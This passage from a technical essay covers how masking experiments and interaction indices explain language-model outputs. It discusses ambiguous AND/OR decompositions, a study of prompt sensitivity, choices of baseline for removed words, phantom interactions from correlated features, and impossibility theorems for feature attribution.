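Even after running every mask, an experimenter can describe the results in more than one way. If either A or B is enough to produce an output of 1, they can write this as one OR term with an effect of 1, or as three AND terms with effects of 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair. Both descriptions match the results exactly. The OR is easier to read, but that doesn't show that the model contains anything like an OR.

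Qin and colleagues use AND and OR terms together, following a method that Li and Zhang published in 2023. It splits the output for each set T of kept features into two parts:

- v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T)
- v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

The AND terms are the Möbius coefficients of v_and. To get the OR terms, we apply the same formula to v_or with kept and masked features swapped, then reverse the sign. The terms reproduce every output for any γ, so there are infinitely many exact splits. The method searches for the γ that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute values.

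This works for the pure OR. The sum is 3 if all the output goes into AND terms, 2 if γ is zero and 1 if all of it goes into the OR term. But many splits often tie for the smallest sum. In the invented two-feature example, A adds 1.69 to the log-odds and B adds 0.95, with no interaction, for a sum of 2.64. We can get the same four outputs with 1.19 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.5 for "A or B" and 0.5 for "A and B". These values also sum to 2.64, so the rule can't distinguish a prompt with no interactions from one with two.

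Choosing the split with the fewest terms would break that tie, but on the probability scale it fails too:

| Term | One split | Another split |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.030 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.030 |
| A and B | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Sum | 0.203 | 0.203 |

These splits match the first two of the three invented collections of 1,000 questions, which had the same averages but contained different kinds of question. Any splits whose terms are all positive have the same sum, because the terms must add up to the total gain from the empty prompt to the full one.

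### The 2026 study of prompt sensitivity

Qin and colleagues used these terms to study why trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, ARC and MMLU, and put each one into five templates that differed only in capitalization and punctuation, such as "Answer:" and "ANSWER::". The features were the words of the question and its options, and the value function was the log-odds of the correct answer. One question has 13 such words, so each template has 8,192 masks and 16,384 terms. They tested 50 open models from six families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

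When a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction term for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across all the cases where the answer changed, about half of the large terms reversed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most large terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

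The team's sensitivity score averages the relative change in the large terms:

score = average of |I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2]

Here I and I′ are the rescaled sizes of one term under two templates. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every term reverses or vanishes. Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B. They were generally lower for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and for models that use all their parameters on every token. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered them. Terms with many words changed the most, but these four factors mainly stabilised terms with few words.

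The high scores suggest that many large terms under one template are poor predictors of the terms under another. If I and I′ were independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the average score would be about 1.44, and half the terms would reverse sign. Of the 50 models, 43 scored above 1.44. The comparison is rough because the real terms are not normally distributed.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal logic is unstable even when their answers are stable. Part of this instability may simply come from how the terms are calculated. An AND term for k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, which magnifies small changes in them. If a new template shifts every output by an independent random amount, the typical shift is twice as large in a two-word term as in a single output, and 32 times as large in a ten-word term. Terms with many words would then be the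 least stable in any model. Some of the changes may also come from the method choosing a different split for each template. Repeating the analysis with plain Möbius coefficients would test for this second effect, because the outputs determine those coefficients uniquely.

The study calls the terms the model's "inference patterns", citing a theorem that the terms reproduce the model's output on every masked prompt. The theorem is weak support for that name, because it holds for any table of numbers, including 8,192 random ones. Sparsity is better evidence, since a random table would not be sparse. But the proof that networks produce sparse terms assumes, among other things, that a model grows more confident as less of its input is masked. A misleading document breaks that assumption, because unmasking it makes the model less confident in the right answer. The score carries some information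 about behaviour, since models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers. It's reasonable to treat the terms as an exact summary of what the model does under masking, without assuming that the model computes them.

### What it means for a word to be absent

Every number in a masking experiment depends on what replaces the removed text. Take the earlier prompt in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." We ask which city John visits and record 1 if the model answers "San Francisco". Feature A is the sentence about Charlie, and feature B is the sentence about the visits. An ideal reader would give these outputs:

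| How we remove a sentence | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Replace it with another sentence about the same man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion produces an interaction because it makes "He" refer to John, whereas the substitute produces none because "He" still refers to Charlie. The two experiments measure different value functions, so neither is mistaken.

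*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three ways to define an absent feature: setting it to a fixed reference value, averaging over values drawn without regard to the other features, or averaging over values that are likely given the other features. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes the last approach for single tokens. Its method substitutes every token in the model's vocabulary at the same position and weights each result by the probability the model assigns to that token, given the rest of the prompt.

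Suppose a prompt contains "The film was not good", and the model labels the review negative with probability 0.95. Deleting "not" lowers this to 0.05. Another method averages the result over the words that could fill that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 0.3 to "not" and 0.7 to "very", and "very" also gives 0.05, the average is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The natural log of the ratio of the original probability to the new one is 2.94 for deletion and 1.09 for averaging, so "not" seems nearly three times as important under deletion.

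The averaged score can also be negative when another token would have suited the response better. *Probabilistic Attribution* found this in a prompt that began with the word "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score because "entence" suited the response better. Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the non-word "Passentence", yet it turned a garbled response into a coherent one. The replacement can therefore change the model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the meaning of the removed token.

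Placeholders have a similar problem because most language models have no symbol that means "blank". Qin and colleagues used each model's symbol for unknown text where one was available, and its padding symbol otherwise. For many of the Qwen models, the padding symbol also marks the end of a document, so it is not neutral in the middle of a question. Within the Qwen3 family, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters used a symbol meant for padding images, while the smaller models and the 32-billion-parameter model used the end-of-document marker. Differences in interactions across those sizes could therefore be partly due to the placeholders.

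*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of reference input matters for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the output along a path from the reference to the actual input. The experiments tested whether the method's scores could show both which way to change a feature to raise the output and whether small changes to a feature mattered at all. Setting every feature in the reference to zero generally gave worse results than setting every feature to its minimum. These tests used tabular data and images. For a prompt, the most direct check is to repeat the important masks by deleting the text, replacing it with a placeholder, and replacing it with other text. An interaction that appears with only one of these methods probably depends on how the experimenter removed the text.

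### Words that usually occur together

Some words nearly always appear together, so ordinary text doesn't show which of them a model uses. Suppose A and B occur either together or not at all. These four models would then behave identically on every natural prompt:

| The model responds to | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
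| A and B together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Masking separates the four, but only by using prompts that nobody writes. Training did little to constrain the model's behavior on such prompts, so a retrained copy could work equally well and have a different contrast.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. In the table, a ranking that is faithful to the first two models must put A above B in one and B above A in the other, so it isn't stable across equally good models. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave A and B unordered, which makes it incomplete. This limits the conclusions we can draw about a task if they need to survive retraining, but we can still measure what one particular model does.

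Filling the gap with likely values avoids unnatural prompts, but it can create interactions. Suppose the output is the number of features present, and A and B are both present in half of all texts and both absent in the rest. If A is present, B must be too, and vice versa, so the expected output is 1 if we know neither feature, 2 if we know that either one is present and 2 if we know that both are. The contrast is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, although the model only adds. Enouen and Liu call this kind of interaction redundancy. It comes from how the features occur together in the texts, not from how the model combines them.

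### Phantom epistasis

Geneticists learned from a 2014 *Nature* study by Gibran Hemani and colleagues how misleading correlated features can be. The team tested pairs drawn from about 529,000 genetic variants against the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people. They found 501 interactions that passed a very strict significance threshold, and 30 of them also appeared in two further datasets with 2,131 people.

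Wood and colleagues soon repeated the analysis with more complete DNA sequences. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025) reports that none of the 30 interactions stayed significant once the analysis included the variant most strongly associated with the gene's activity, which was missing from the original data. In August 2021, all but one of the authors retracted the original 2014 paper (Retraction Watch, *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics*, 2021).

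Ignatieva and Ferreira use eight DNA sequences to show how an unmeasured variant can make two measured variants appear to interact. Two sequences carry neither measured variant, two carry only the first, two carry only the second and two carry both. The unmeasured variant occurs only in the two sequences that carry both. If it alone raises a trait by 1, the trait is 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the four groups. An AND of the two measured variants would produce the same values, although neither variant has any effect.

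De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis*, found that such false interactions arise when all three variants tend to be inherited together, but not perfectly. In most of the 501 pairs, the two variants were on different chromosomes, so this doesn't explain them. Hemani, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci*, traced the problem to the statistical test. If a measured variant only partly tracks a nearby variant with a strong effect, the remaining variation doesn't have the normal distribution that the test assumes. The test can then produce false interactions even with variants on other chromosomes. In their simulations, though, these false interactions seldom replicated, and their sign agreed between datasets no more often than chance. The original results had replicated better, so this mechanism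 may not account for all of them.

Random masks prevent most phantom interactions. The experimenter decides independently whether to keep each feature, and text that is never masked stays constant, so neither the other features nor the constant text can vary systematically with the presence of a particular pair. Studying stored prompts without masking them can still produce phantom interactions, as in the earlier example of documents that people attach to harder questions.

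Masking can still introduce a hidden third variable through its side effects, such as shortening the prompt. Suppose a model reads only the last 1,000 tokens of a prompt. The sentence with the answer comes first, followed by two irrelevant passages, A and B, of 600 tokens each. The model answers correctly unless both passages are present, because together they push the answer out of range. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the contrast (both − A only − B only + neither) is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. This interaction is real, but it comes from the prompt's length and is not evidence that the model combines what the passages say. If each removed passage were replaced with irrelevant text of the same length, the model would fail in all four cases and the contrast would be 0.

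Smaller changes in length and position may also matter. Qin and colleagues compared templates with an added colon to templates with different capitalization. In nine of ten models that use all their parameters on every token, the added colon changed the interactions more than the capitalization did. The differences were small, at most about 0.1 on a score from 0 to 2, but they are still a reason to include filler text of the same length as a control.

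### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Masking experiments don't show where in the model two features combine. Suppose an answer appears only when the prompt contains both A and B. One part of the model may respond only when both are present. Or A and B may each add evidence for the answer, with neither providing enough alone. They may also help with successive steps, as in the example of Siemiatycki and Thomas. All three can produce the same table of outputs, and more masks of the same features wouldn't distinguish them.

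Looking inside the model can help. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that follows the score of an output token backwards through a single run of the network. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, take varying amounts from each earlier word. UNPACK holds these amounts fixed at their values from that run. The remaining calculation is mostly addition, so UNPACK can divide credit for the output among components and trace the routes between them.

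The test of UNPACK used unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Alice and Bob, and stop just before naming the person Bob gives something to. GPT-2 small supplies the missing name, "Alice". Researchers had already intervened on the model's components to work out how it does this. Some attention heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and their signal reaches other heads that suppress the repeated name. This is an interaction between two words with a known route through the model. UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases for each of the three known connections, with a median rank of 3 or better.

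A component can get a lot of credit without having much causal effect. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer got a lot of credit on every prompt, including those that didn't involve the task. On control prompts without the repeated name, the known components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at credit in the original prompts would have included components that don't matter for the task. Holding the model's choices fixed is also a limitation, because masking a word can change them.

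Combining internal tracing with masking would give stronger evidence. If tracing suggests that one component combines A and B, the experimenter can disable it and rerun the prompt with neither feature, with each alone and with both. If the contrast falls to zero while the separate effects stay the same, the component is probably needed for the interaction. If the contrast comes only from converting log-odds into probabilities, there may be no such component. The test requires access to the model's internals, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as disabling a component, just as masking requires deciding what counts as removing a word.

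### The impossibility theorems

The limits so far concern the experiment itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what a reader can infer from the scores, even if someone calculates them perfectly. Their main theorem covers any scoring method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where f is the model, x is the actual input and X is drawn from a baseline distribution μ.
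- **Linear:** if f is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both. The reader wants to know how the output behaves as feature j moves within a distance δ of its actual value xⱼ, and has to choose between two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output may rise with the feature in one and fall in the other. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting g₀, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability of correctly rejecting g₀ when the model behaves like g₁. The theorem states that, for any rule based only on the scores,

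specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline gives positive probability to values inside that interval but outside the range.
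2. For each candidate behaviour g, the possible models include every function that equals g(xⱼ′) whenever feature j has a value xⱼ′ in the range, whatever the other features are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces everywhere else.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption if the candidate behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both, so a model whose output rises near x can have the same score as one whose output falls. For example, suppose a model has a single feature whose baseline is always 0 and whose actual value is 1, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Completeness forces the score to be 1, but the output may rise or fall as the feature increases slightly above 1.

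To test whether real models avoid the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Methods that use only small changes to the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. These results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, though the networks were small and none was a language model.

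The theorem doesn't apply directly to masking, because a masked feature is either present or absent, with no values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few values. A position in a prompt can hold thousands of different words, so the result is relevant to rewording. We can't infer the effect of writing "novice" from scores that compare "expert" with a blank.

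Masking has a simpler version of the same problem. A feature's Shapley value alone isn't enough to predict what deleting the feature would do, as we saw with the two instructions that each reverse the answer.

Interaction indices only partly avoid this problem. For two features, the loss from deleting one equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction contrast, so reporting both numbers is enough to calculate that loss. With more features, Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap scores for groups of up to k features are enough to answer every such question if and only if the possible models contain no interactions among more than k features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case k = 1, so they are enough only if there are no interactions.

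The three-feature AND has the same Faith-Shap scores for single features and pairs as a model with no three-way interaction. Deleting one feature from the full prompt lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the AND but only to 1/6 in the other model, so these scores alone aren't enough to predict the effect of a deletion when a larger interaction may be present. Reporting scores for groups of every size removes this ambiguity, but it requires as many numbers as there are masked prompts and still doesn't show how rewording the prompt would change the output.

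Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model to answer it. They calculate how many runs this takes when we know a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the features do, and we want to know whether a change of up to 5% in the features can move it by 1%. Their formula implies that five random tests of one feature would detect this at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, it takes about 20,000 tests. No comparable limit applies to how much one new word can change a model's answer, so questions about rewording are harder to settle. But we can find out what deleting a particular sentence would do by simply deleting it and running the prompt again.
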